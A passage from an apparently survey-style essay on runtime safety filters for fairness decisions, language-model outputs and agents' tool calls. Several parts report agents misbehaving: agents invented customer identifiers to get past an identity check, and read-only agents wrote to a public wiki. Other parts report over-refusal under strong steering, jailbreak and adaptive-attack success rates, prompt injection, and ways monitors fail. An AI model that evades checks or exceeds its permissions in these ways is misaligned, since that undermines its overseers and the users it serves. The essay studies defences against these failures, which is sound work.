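If the underlying system favours A 65 per cent of the time, A's share settles at about 61.5 per cent with this shield, still above half. To bring it down to half, the shield must still transfer 23 per cent of A's slots when the shares are already equal. The designer can do this with a function that reaches zero somewhere below 0.5. In the long run, such a shield overrides 15 per cent of all decisions, the difference between 65 and 50.

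With a function that meets this condition, the share provably converges to the target with probability 1, provided the system's own tendency doesn't change. The shield can estimate that tendency if it is unknown. If the tendency changes over time, the proof guarantees only that the share eventually stays within a range.

Their short-term guarantee is weaker. With a target of 0.5 and limits of 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of being outside the limits at decision t is at most 2e^(−t/3,200). This bound falls below 5 per cent only after about 11,800 decisions. They acknowledge that it is loose early on, and their design method calculates the exact probabilities for that stage. No shield can control the first few decisions well, because after four applicants the acceptance rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent.

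The method also works for the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. In tests on 500 people at a time, energy shields, which had a long-run limit of 0.075, ended with an average gap of 0.026 after about 25 overrides. Dynamic shields, which only had to keep the gap below 0.15, ended with 0.072 after about six. The comparison therefore mainly shows how many more overrides the stricter target requires.

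### Equal applicants on different days

In the lending example, the shield could let the model reject two applicants from group B and then have to accept a third whose form is identical to theirs. Similar people then get different results depending on who applied earlier. The shield may also narrow the gap by rejecting someone from A whom the model would have accepted, if that carries a smaller penalty. It explicitly uses group membership to decide individual cases. If an American employer did this with race, the practice would count as discrimination under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion.

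The best reply is that the history is sometimes a proper reason for a decision. In the main example in *Fairness Shields*, a company in a country with two official languages wants enough speakers of each on its customer service team. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that a run of strong candidates from one language group could unbalance the team even if the hiring model aims for balance in the long term. A team with plenty of speakers of one language needs speakers of the other. The case for using history is weaker for loans, where one borrower's outcome would depend on the loans of strangers.

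Designers can reduce the unfairness to individuals by penalizing the shield more for overriding confident recommendations, so that it mostly changes borderline decisions. Cano and colleagues suggest such penalties, though their experiments penalized every override equally. They also suggest letting the shield adjust the advice given to a human expert, who can then correct an absurd result. In that case, the guarantee covers only the advice, not the final decisions.

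Energy shields avoid sudden changes in treatment. After 500 decisions, one more can move an average by at most 0.002. In the advertising example, if A's share is near 60 per cent, this changes the chance of an override by less than 0.2 percentage points. Two equal candidates who arrive one after the other would therefore face almost the same odds, although their outcomes may differ. If they arrive months apart, their odds may also be quite different.

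## Do safety filters inside a language model constrain what its text means?

A fairness shield only has to handle yes-or-no decisions, but researchers have also built filters that act inside a language model as it generates text. Some control the form of the text exactly. More ambitious filters control a score that a classifier gives to the text or to numbers inside the network, so their usefulness depends on how well the score tracks meaning.

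### Forbidding tokens with a grammar

Software that receives a model's output often needs it in a strict format, such as a valid database query. *Constrained decoding* guarantees the format. A formal grammar defines which strings are valid, and a parser, a program that reads text according to the grammar, follows the output as it grows. At each step:

1. The parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid string.
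2. The decoder sets the probability of every other token to zero (a *mask*).
3. The decoder rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then picks a token.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) presents grammar-constrained decoding as a method for any model whose next-token probabilities are available. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), the main complication is that a model's tokens don't match the units of the grammar. For example, one token may contain the end of a number and the bracket after it.

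In control terms, the parser tracks the state exactly, each token has a known effect on it, and blocking a token always works. The safe set consists of the prefixes that can still become valid strings. However, *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) notes that the guarantee doesn't cover whether the model ever finishes or whether a program it writes does the right thing. A hospital can force its assistant to write appointment times in the form "10:30", but the grammar will also accept "11:30" for a 10:30 appointment.

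### How a mask changes the answers

Masking can also distort how often the model gives each valid answer. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with a model that writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The grammar allows any string that starts with 1, but a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings, each of which should have probability 1/17. The mask allows either digit at the start, and the model picks each with probability 1/2. After a 0, the mask allows only zeros, so the model writes 00000 half the time.

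The mask takes account of whether a valid ending exists, but not of how likely the model is to reach one. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the correction. Let s be the probability that the unconstrained model, continuing from a given opening, ends up with a valid string. The correct probability of the next token v is

p(v | opening) × s(opening + v) / s(opening).

At the start, s is 17/32. After a 0 it is 1/16, so 0 should have a probability of 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17. For a real model, computing s means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) describes as generally impractical. A developer can instead generate complete answers without a mask and discard the invalid ones. This keeps the valid answers in the right proportions, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that there is no limit on how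 many attempts it may take.

Masking forbidden tokens distorts a model's output most when the model puts most of its probability on them, and *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the distortion accumulates from step to step. Suppose a hospital bans the word "diabetes". After "Ms Jones suffers from", the model gives that word a probability of 97 per cent, "epilepsy" 2 per cent and "high" (as in "high blood sugar") 1 per cent. Masking "diabetes" raises "epilepsy" to 67 per cent and "high" to 33 per cent. The banned word never appears, but the assistant either states a false diagnosis or reveals the true one in other words.

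### Scoring each candidate token

To block a meaning instead of a word, a filter needs a function h that is positive when the text is acceptable. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, proposed using a control barrier function for this, and their later paper, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), gives fuller results. The state is the text so far, and the dynamics consist of adding a token. Their goal was cheerful text, so they took h from a version of RoBERTa, a small language model, that classifies sentiment:

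h = positive score − the larger of the negative and neutral scores.

After text x, the filter allows token t only if

h(x + t) ≥ γ h(x),

where γ is between 0 and 1. If h is 0.6 and γ is 0.5, the next token may lower h to 0.3 but no further. With γ = 0, h only has to stay non-negative, and with γ = 1 it may never fall. The filter goes through the tokens from the most likely downwards until it has 30 that pass. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that their rule changes the model's probabilities as little as the barrier condition allows. That proof does not show that a permitted token always exists.

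Tests of the filter used Llama 3 8B and 50 five-token openings from Reddit that the model continued in a non-positive way without the filter. A separate language model's ratings of positiveness averaged 0.242 without the filter, between 0.350 and 0.385 for γ up to 0.8, and 0.660 for γ = 1. At γ = 1, the filter rejected about 10,500 tokens per answer, compared with a few hundred at lower settings. One answer began sensibly with "I agree with you on almost every point" and ended in a string of hashtags, including "#lovely", "#easter" and "#eaa". The classifier is a Twitter model, which may explain why hashtags raised its score. With γ = 0, h stayed positive even while the text complained that there were far too many 3D games.

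The classifier also has to judge unfinished sentences, although it was trained on whole texts. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a filter may stop at "clumsy". They tried a version that writes three tokens before checking h, but this helps only if the sentence becomes acceptable within those three tokens. *RBCBF*, a newer method, can go back and replace earlier text.

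### Steering internal activations

Other filters act before the model computes its token probabilities. The network processes text in layers, and each layer represents each token as a list of numbers called *activations* (1,536 in Qwen2-1.5B, 4,096 in Llama 2 7B). Researchers train a classifier to separate the activations of safe and unsafe text. When the classifier classifies the activations as unsafe, the filter edits them at one layer, and the later layers use the edited activations to compute the next token.

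In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen and colleagues use a polytope, a region with flat sides, as the safe region. Each side is a linear condition on features that a small network extracts from the activations. One can read h as the slack in the condition closest to failing. If a condition fails, the filter takes a few steps of numerical optimisation towards the nearest activations that satisfy them all. The filter does not model how activations change from one token to the next.

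In tests with nine kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.3 per cent on Llama 2 7B, from 55.8 to 3.3 on Ministral-8B and from 27.6 to 11.8 on Qwen2-1.5B. Scores on a general-knowledge test hardly changed. Chen and colleagues also replaced the polytope with an ordinary neural network of the same size. It classified the examples more accurately on all three models (97 per cent against 91 on Llama 2) but gave worse protection. One likely reason is that accuracy is measured on activations from real text, whereas steering may produce activations that correspond to no text. They also found that the steered Ministral model could write incoherent text under many attacks. A test of attack success would probably count these replies as good defences because they contain no usable instructions.

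Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, add a barrier condition. Their h is a learned function b of the activations a at layer 20. They treat the change in activations between one token and the next as a velocity u that the filter can choose freely, and pick the u closest to the model's own change that satisfies

∇b(a) · u + αb(a) ≥ 0.

The gradient ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest, and α sets the strength of the correction. A formula gives the answer directly, so steering a token on Qwen2-1.5B took 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 191 for the polytope method. Several barriers can also be merged into one smooth function that never exceeds the smallest of them. With α = 0.01, the results in per cent, before and after steering, were:

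| Model | Success of nine known attacks | Success of an adaptive attack | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 |

The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model, and the researchers kept it out of the training data. It still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. Stronger steering stops more attacks but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, steering at α = 1 cut the adaptive attack's success to 3 per cent, but the model then refused 77 per cent of harmless requests and its general-knowledge score fell from 56 to 38 per cent.

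It is unclear what the learned function b measures. The training data mark every token of a harmful reply as unsafe, even innocuous opening words, so b may partly detect what kind of conversation is under way. In another experiment, Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers, each on one category of risk. On average, a single barrier reduced harmful replies across all 14 categories from 22.8 to 4.7 per cent, and the merged barrier reduced them to 0.9 per cent. This broad effect helps general safety, but it means that a developer who trained a barrier on privacy violations could not assume that it measured privacy.

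Tran and colleagues say that their guarantee depends on the barriers capturing the intended property, and that it covers activations rather than text. The guarantee also allows violations to shrink gradually. With α = 0.01 in their simplified dynamics, a violation shrinks by about 1 per cent per token, so 37 per cent of it could remain after 100 tokens.

### Predicting offensive text

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) predict how offensive a reply will become. Their state is the layer-20 activations of the latest token, and for the dynamics they assume that the model always picks the most likely next token. The margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text is offensive, according to a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the value of a state is the lowest margin from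 now until the end of the reply, and a neural network learns to predict it. When the predicted value is too low, the filter tries small random changes to the activations and keeps the one with the highest predicted value.

They tested five models with between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters. On Llama 2 7B, the more cautious version of their monitor caught 98.5 per cent of offensive replies and correctly passed 75 per cent of the others. If a tenth of replies were offensive, 1,000 replies would produce about 98 correct alarms and 225 false ones. The first correct alarm came on average between the 7th and 12th tokens. For prompts that had previously led to offensive replies, steering made between 54 per cent (Falcon-7B) and 85 per cent (Qwen2-1.5B) of the new replies inoffensive.

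The experiment used the same tweet classifier to provide the training margins and to judge the final outputs, so it shows that the filter improves the classifier's score but not whether people would agree with the classifier. In one example, Llama 2 continued a prompt with a description of sexual violence against a child. The steered version instead asked how you would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", which is less offensive but makes no sense.

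### A theorem about the first token

Each layer of a language model adds a change to the activations, much as a computer solves a differential equation in small steps. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, explain how this lets control theorists treat depth in the network as time. Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, used such a model to study a controller that moves only one token, placed in front of the prompt. The state is the position of every token's activations on the surface of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. The dynamics include attention, the mechanism through which the first token affects the last, and

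h = threshold − toxicity score of the last token.

Moving the first token changes how fast the last one is moving, as an accelerator changes a car's speed, so the barrier condition involves a second derivative. Silvestre and colleagues prove that this indirect control is enough for almost every setting of the attention weights. The proof assumes only that the toxicity score is smooth and that, at every point near or beyond the threshold, it changes in some direction. The proof would also hold for a score that measured resemblance to Shakespeare, so it cannot show that a score is the right one.

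An ordinary barrier lets h approach zero. To keep it above a margin ε, Singh and colleagues use a *barrier Lyapunov function*, a penalty that grows without limit as h falls towards ε:

V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε)).

In their simulation the threshold is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. The penalty is 0.41 at h = 0.3, 0.69 at h = 0.2 and 4.6 at h = 0.101. The filter picks the smallest change to the planned control that ensures

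dV/dt ≤ −β(V(h) − V(h_c)),

where h_c is a target clearance, here 0.3, and β sets the speed of recovery. With β = 2, h must rise at a rate of at least 0.115 when it is at 0.2. At 0.3 it may not fall, and at 0.4 it may fall at a rate of up to 0.28.

By the theorem, h never drops below its starting value or 0.3, whichever is smaller. Since h must start above 0.1, the toxicity score stays below 0.4. The proof assumes that the filter updates continuously, that it can apply corrections of any strength, and that h isn't falling too fast at the start. The guarantee lasts only while the tokens remain in a region where the control works, and someone has to check that region for each trained model. The mathematical model omits the separate layers of a real network and the random choice of tokens, and Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed systems.

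The simulation had two tokens moving on a circle. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary barrier. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3 per cent broke the 0.1 margin, possibly because a computer updates the control in steps. The extra clearance took 56 times as much control effort. When an adversary disturbed the control slightly, the score crossed the threshold in 18 per cent of runs, compared with 55 per cent for the ordinary barrier.

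### From the score to the meaning

Many toxicity classifiers aren't smooth enough for this method, so the filter has to use a smooth substitute. Singh and colleagues bound the error this introduces. If the substitute's score never differs from the original classifier's by more than η, keeping the substitute's score at least ε below the threshold keeps the original's at least ε − η below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, ε is 0.10 and η is 0.04. The filter keeps the substitute's score at or below 0.40, so the original score is at most 0.44, which is 0.06 below the threshold.

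Extending the rule from the original classifier to human judgement quickly becomes impractical, because the margin must exceed the classifier's largest error. Suppose people would rate a politely worded but cruel sentence at 0.9 and the classifier gives it 0.1. The margin would have to exceed 0.8, but no margin can be larger than the threshold of 0.5. Tests on sample sentences also estimate how often errors occur, not how large the worst one is. A classifier that is right about 99 per cent of test sentences may be badly wrong about the rest. Steering makes this worse, because the filter moves the model towards low scores whether or not they are deserved.

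Language models only partly meet the other conditions for using a safety filter from control theory. The filter can observe all of the text and activations, but not what the reader knows. It can compute the exact effect of adding a token. The activation methods are less exact because they assume that activations move freely or that the model always picks the most likely token, and they do not predict the user's next message. The filter can be strong enough to reach almost any score, which is part of the problem because it can do so with hashtags. A chatbot can fall back on stopping or giving a fixed refusal, but a refusal can also leak a secret.

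### Replacing toxicity with privacy, fairness or truth

For privacy, a classifier that reads only the text cannot serve as h, because a breach depends on who receives the information. When the secret is known in advance, there is an alternative that needs no classifier. The operator computes the token probabilities twice, once with the real diagnosis in the record and once with a different one. Suppose the reply "I can't discuss that" begins with a token that has a probability of 0.30 if the patient has HIV and 0.01 if not. A visitor who knows this can multiply the odds of HIV by 30. These factors multiply over a reply, so ten tokens with a factor of 1.2 each give a factor of about 6. One could therefore define

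h = ln(largest permitted factor) − |sum of the logarithms of the factors so far|.

The operator can calculate this margin exactly, although none of the experiments above used one like it. The calculation must use the probabilities after filtering, since the filter's choices could reveal the diagnosis. The operator would also have to list the secrets and their alternatives, and write a separate rule that lets the surgeon learn the diagnosis.

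When the output is a decision, fairness has an exact h, which is the permitted gap between groups minus the current gap. A single piece of prose has no gap between groups to measure. The operator could compare the token probabilities for two prompts that differ only in "he" and "she", but limiting the difference would also suppress appropriate differences, such as those in some medical advice.

Text rarely becomes false gradually. After "the clinic opens at", one digit decides whether the sentence is true, so a barrier has no gradual move towards falsehood to slow down. A filter that checks each candidate token could block the wrong digit, but only if it has the right one. If it used a confidence score instead, it would favour whatever wording raised the score. When an official record settles the question, a grammar that restricts the output is enough. A hospital can fix the words "Your appointment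 is at" and allow only the time in its booking system to follow. It has to fix the whole sentence, because a model free to choose the other words could write "Your appointment is no longer at 10". The filter then controls what the sentence means, because a person chose its words.

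## Is it easier to constrain an agent's actions than its words?

A filter on an agent's words has to interpret what they mean. But an agent also acts by calling tools that send emails, pay bills or search databases, and a program can check many of these calls without interpreting any prose. For example, an email tool needs an address, which software can compare with a list of hospital staff. Some researchers therefore apply the specification to the agent's tool calls.

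An agent's tool calls provide much of what a safety filter from control theory needs. They are discrete, and the scaffolding can log each one and hold it until a filter approves it. Many of their effects are predictable. A $40 payment lowers the balance by $40, so the filter can calculate how close the payment would bring the agent to a spending limit. The fallback, blocking the call, is usually but not always safe.

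The filter must also catch every action that matters, and some are easy to miss. A tool that only reads web pages can still send information out, because the web address it requests may contain a secret. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI agents that had permission only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents.

### A filter trained on outcomes

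Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes instead of wording. Their filter, ReGuard, is a language model with one billion parameters. They trained it with reinforcement learning in a simulator to estimate the value from reachability theory and to replace any action that would make this value negative.

In a driving test, each system read a written description of the car's position and the obstacles, then steered left, right or straight ahead. With each system in full control of the car, the results were:

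| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter that saw the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The third row is good evidence for training on outcomes rather than on opinions about each action. But ReGuard overestimates its ability to recover, as it flagged only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own fallback failed.

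The shopping test started with a cart that could exceed a $50 budget, and the agent could remove at most five items before checkout. An agent that removes cheap items first may reach a point where its remaining removals cannot bring the cart within budget. ReGuard kept to the budget for seven of the eight starting carts (87.5 per cent), the same rate as GPT-4o, while the small model it was built from did so for five (62.5 per cent). With only eight carts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for ReGuard's success rate is 47 to almost 100 per cent.

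A third test shows how much control a filter loses when it can only give advice. ReGuard wrote driving advice to another language model, which played the driver. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct action each time, so it only had to word the advice persuasively. With an ordinary simulated driver, 84.9 per cent of trips succeeded, about as many as when the best filter steered the car itself. With one that responded only to advice that sounded urgent, the figure fell to 53.3 per cent.

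Pandya and colleagues point out that training requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, which many fields lack, and that each filter enforces only one fixed specification. A hospital would struggle to simulate everything that might follow from a leaked diagnosis, and might have to train a new filter whenever it changed its rules.

### Rules checked before each tool call

Written rules don't require a simulator, and people can change them without retraining a model. The simplest look only at the pending call, such as a rule that refuses any payment above $1,000. However, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that text planted in an email or web page can steer an agent into a harmful sequence of calls that each look ordinary. For example, opening a patient's record and emailing an outside address may each be fine, but a hospital might forbid the second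 after the first unless the log contains the patient's consent. In temporal logic, with □ meaning "now and at every later step", that rule is

□(read → □(send → consent)).

Here "read" is true when the agent opens the record, "send" when it emails an outside address, and "consent" whenever the log contains the patient's consent. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, check such rules by *progression*. After each step, a program rewrites the rule as a condition on the rest of the run:

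| Step | Event | Consent in log | Decision | Condition on the rest of the run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Agent emails a supplier | No | Allow | □(read → □(send → consent)) |
| 2 | Agent opens Ms Jones's record | No | Allow | □(send → consent) |
| 3 | Agent tries to email her employer | No | Block | □(send → consent) |
| 4 | Clerk logs her consent | Yes | – | □(send → consent) |
| 5 | Agent emails her insurer | Yes | Allow | □(send → consent) |

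At step 3, allowing the email would reduce the rule to "false", which means no continuation could satisfy it. The filter therefore blocks the call and leaves the condition unchanged. The run also shows two weaknesses. If the agent could write to the consent log, it could give itself permission. Once Ms Jones has agreed to let the hospital contact her insurer, the rule also allows an email to her employer, so the log should record who may receive the information.

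The rule is also too strict in one respect. After step 2, it would block another email to the supplier, even one about printer paper. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, address this with FORGE, a tool that tracks which earlier events may have influenced each action. Its rules are in Datalog, a small language for querying databases. The hospital's rule could be

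Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), HasSecret(a), not HasConsent(a).

This rule blocks action a if it sends something outside, carries a secret and lacks consent. Two more rules define "HasSecret", under which an event has a secret if it is a sensitive input or depends on an event that has one. A separate purchasing agent that never received the record could therefore email the supplier. This gain disappears if one agent does everything, because FORGE must treat anything an agent has read as a possible influence on what it does next.

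Datalog always gives a definite answer, and FORGE works however the language model behaves. FORGE's guarantee assumes that the software intercepts every action, that the facts are right, and that the policy expresses what the user intended. FORGE can translate policies from ordinary language, but if it mistranslates one, the third assumption fails.

Software directly supplies most of the facts about tool calls, but a rule such as "greet the customer warmly before asking for details" requires someone to judge the words. Alamdari and colleagues' proof that their method gives correct verdicts assumes that these judgements are perfect. They recommend using language models to label individual events and logic to check the order. In three simulated environments, small models used this way detected violations more accurately than much larger models that judged the whole log themselves. Giving the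 large models perfect labels did not reliably help.

The judges' difficulty was keeping track of the order of events. In another experiment, models read made-up logs and had to say whether event A occurred and was later followed by event B. Smaller models began to make more mistakes when about ten steps separated the two events, and as the gap grew they did little better than chance. The strongest models handled this pattern but not more complicated ones. A formal monitor with correct labels makes no such mistakes, however long the log.

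General-purpose rules can raise many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) reports that the rules in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* were triggered in 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.

### After the filter blocks an action

Blocking bad actions doesn't ensure that the agent does the job. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah (2026) tested two fairly small models on airline and retail customer service tasks. A filter stopped up to 94 per cent of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks safely. After a block, they recovered at most 21 per cent of the time, and almost never in the complex retail tasks. Most of the unsafe successes came from agents that invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check. The filter monitored actions but had no fallback to guide the agent back to the task.

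*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) avoids this by enforcing its rules while the model is writing the tool call, so the model produces a permitted call instead. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report that this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 per cent and its task success from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. They rate the certainty of this kind of result, and of Sah's kind, as very low because each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

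### Labels that record where data came from

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and tracks them as the agent works. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), an agent's messages, actions and tool arguments get their labels from the data it has read, and a program checks these labels before each tool call. One label lists who may read the data, and another marks it as trusted or untrusted. Suppose a surgeon, a nurse and the patient may read a medical record, and the surgeon, the nurse and a porter may read the ward's timetable. Only the surgeon and the nurse may read a message based on both. Anything the agent produces from an untrusted source is also marked untrusted.

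The trust label protects against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Under a typical policy, an agent that has read untrusted text cannot take important actions without approval.

Labels can also prevent the leak in which a hospital assistant says "I can't discuss that" only about patients with HIV. If the assistant opens the record whenever a visitor asks about a patient, every reply carries the record's label, and the visitor isn't allowed to receive any reply, whatever it says. This is a cautious way to enforce noninterference without comparing runs. It requires checking replies as well as tool calls, and *SPA* (2026) checks what the agent displays to its user. The drawback is that it also blocks harmless replies, such as directions to the lift, once the assistant has opened the record.

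This over-caution is the method's main weakness. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains, nobody can yet tell which inputs influenced a language model's output, so the output must carry the labels of every input. In a long task, the restrictions accumulate until the agent can do very little. One remedy is to keep untrusted text away from the main model. A second model without tools reads the text and answers questions about it, and the main model can pass the text along without seeing it.

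Another remedy is to allow exceptions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes *endorsement*, which treats chosen untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose, and *declassification*, which permits a particular release of secret data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use endorsement in an agent called Prudentia. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. Prudentia omits blanket declassification because whether releasing private information is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, which is also the central idea of contextual integrity.

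Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier label systems reduced task completion by up to 30 per cent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with hidden attacks. Their agent, Prudentia, also uses labels but takes the policy into account when planning. Using OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed 59.1 per cent of the tasks without any human approval. An agent without labels that needed approval for every important action completed only 24.3 per cent without approval. Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE was about as secure as information-flow control on AgentDojo and completed substantially more tasks.

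Kim and colleagues extended labels to the command line, where an agent can run almost any program. Their system, Flowsh, tracks which files and websites each command uses. They tested it with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, each run three times, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks. In the attack tests, they assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls everything the model writes once the hidden instruction reaches it.

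| | Unrestricted agent | Flowsh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attacks, no approvals | 51 of 51 | 0 of 40 |
| Office tasks completed, no approvals | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, no approvals | 77.9% | 61.8% |
| Office tasks completed, with approvals | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approval requests per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.2 |

Without approvals, Flowsh completed 6 of the 27 office-task runs that involved both confidential and untrusted data, and all 24 of the others. It probably blocked some harmless actions, because it gives one label to a whole command. If a command opens a confidential file, Flowsh treats the command's later web requests as confidential even if they have nothing to do with the file.

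The results with approvals assume a perfect approver, who refuses every action influenced by an attack and allows all others. Real users are less careful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that people approve about 93 per cent of the permission requests from Claude Code, its programming agent, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Fewer requests might help, but the researchers did not test this.

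Stopping every attack also doesn't prevent every breach of privacy. The policy in these tests let the agent send confidential data to anyone, as long as no untrusted text had influenced it. This stops thieves, but a hospital assistant that picked the wrong address by mistake could still email a diagnosis to the patient's employer. Flowsh can enforce a stricter policy, though Kim and colleagues expect it might require more approvals.

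### Turning regulations into rules

Someone has to write the rules and choose the labels for every workplace. Dantas and colleagues list this among the field's open problems, because it takes expert effort that doesn't scale to all the places where people use agents. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, used language models to extract rules from regulations and to judge which ones could be tested:

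| Document | Rules | Testable | Testable from inputs and outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |

Much of HIPAA concerns individual disclosures, which a filter on an agent's tool calls can check as they happen. The articles from the AI Act, however, include duties such as recording why a provider needed sensitive data to look for bias. An auditor can check those records, but the filter can't.

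The extraction also covered only 76 per cent of the HIPAA passages in which human annotators had found rules, and 55 per cent of those in the AI Act. A missing prohibition is dangerous because most filters allow anything the rules don't forbid. A hospital could instead block everything the rules don't permit, but then every missing permission would stop legitimate work.

The rules that the software does extract may be wrong. In a benchmark cited by Dantas and colleagues, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were well formed 96.1 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 per cent of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. Newer models may do better. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) gives the model the easier job of filling in a fixed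 template, which an ordinary program then converts into access rules. This prevents badly formed rules, but a wrong entry in the template could still give the wrong person access to a patient's record.

### What carries over from words to actions

Of the three properties, privacy is best suited to constraints on actions, because much of it depends on who receives which information and under what conditions, and tools can record most of that. But facts that the model memorised in training have no label, so a filter cannot identify them as private. A permitted message may also reveal too much. Suppose a patient allows the hospital to tell her employer when she will return to work, and the assistant writes, "She'll be back on Monday, once her insulin is sorted out." The recipient and purpose are correct, but the sentence reveals her diagnosis. The hospital can prevent this with a form that has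 space only for a date.

Constraining an agent's actions can enforce fairness only when the decision is itself an action, such as approving a loan or inviting someone to an interview. A filter can count these calls by group and limit the gap between groups, as fairness shields do, but it needs to know each person's group. Research on agents has barely addressed this. Alamdari and colleagues leave fairness to future work, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety and privacy in agents, discusses it only as background. An agent can also treat people unequally while making the same tool calls, for example by giving one applicant detailed advice and another a single line.

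Constraining an agent's actions helps least with truthfulness, because a false statement can do harm without any further action. In a 2024 case that Alamdari and colleagues cite, Air Canada was held responsible for false statements by its chatbot. A filter on payments and database queries would not have stopped those statements. Trust labels don't prevent false statements either, because they record a claim's source, not whether it is true. Kolluri and colleagues say that their method does not prevent hallucinations or misunderstood tasks.

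A filter can still catch a falsehood that an agent enters into a tool if there is a reliable record to check it against. Dantas and colleagues propose checking every identifier an agent supplies against a database. This would catch an invented customer number like those in Sah's tests, unless the number belonged to another customer.
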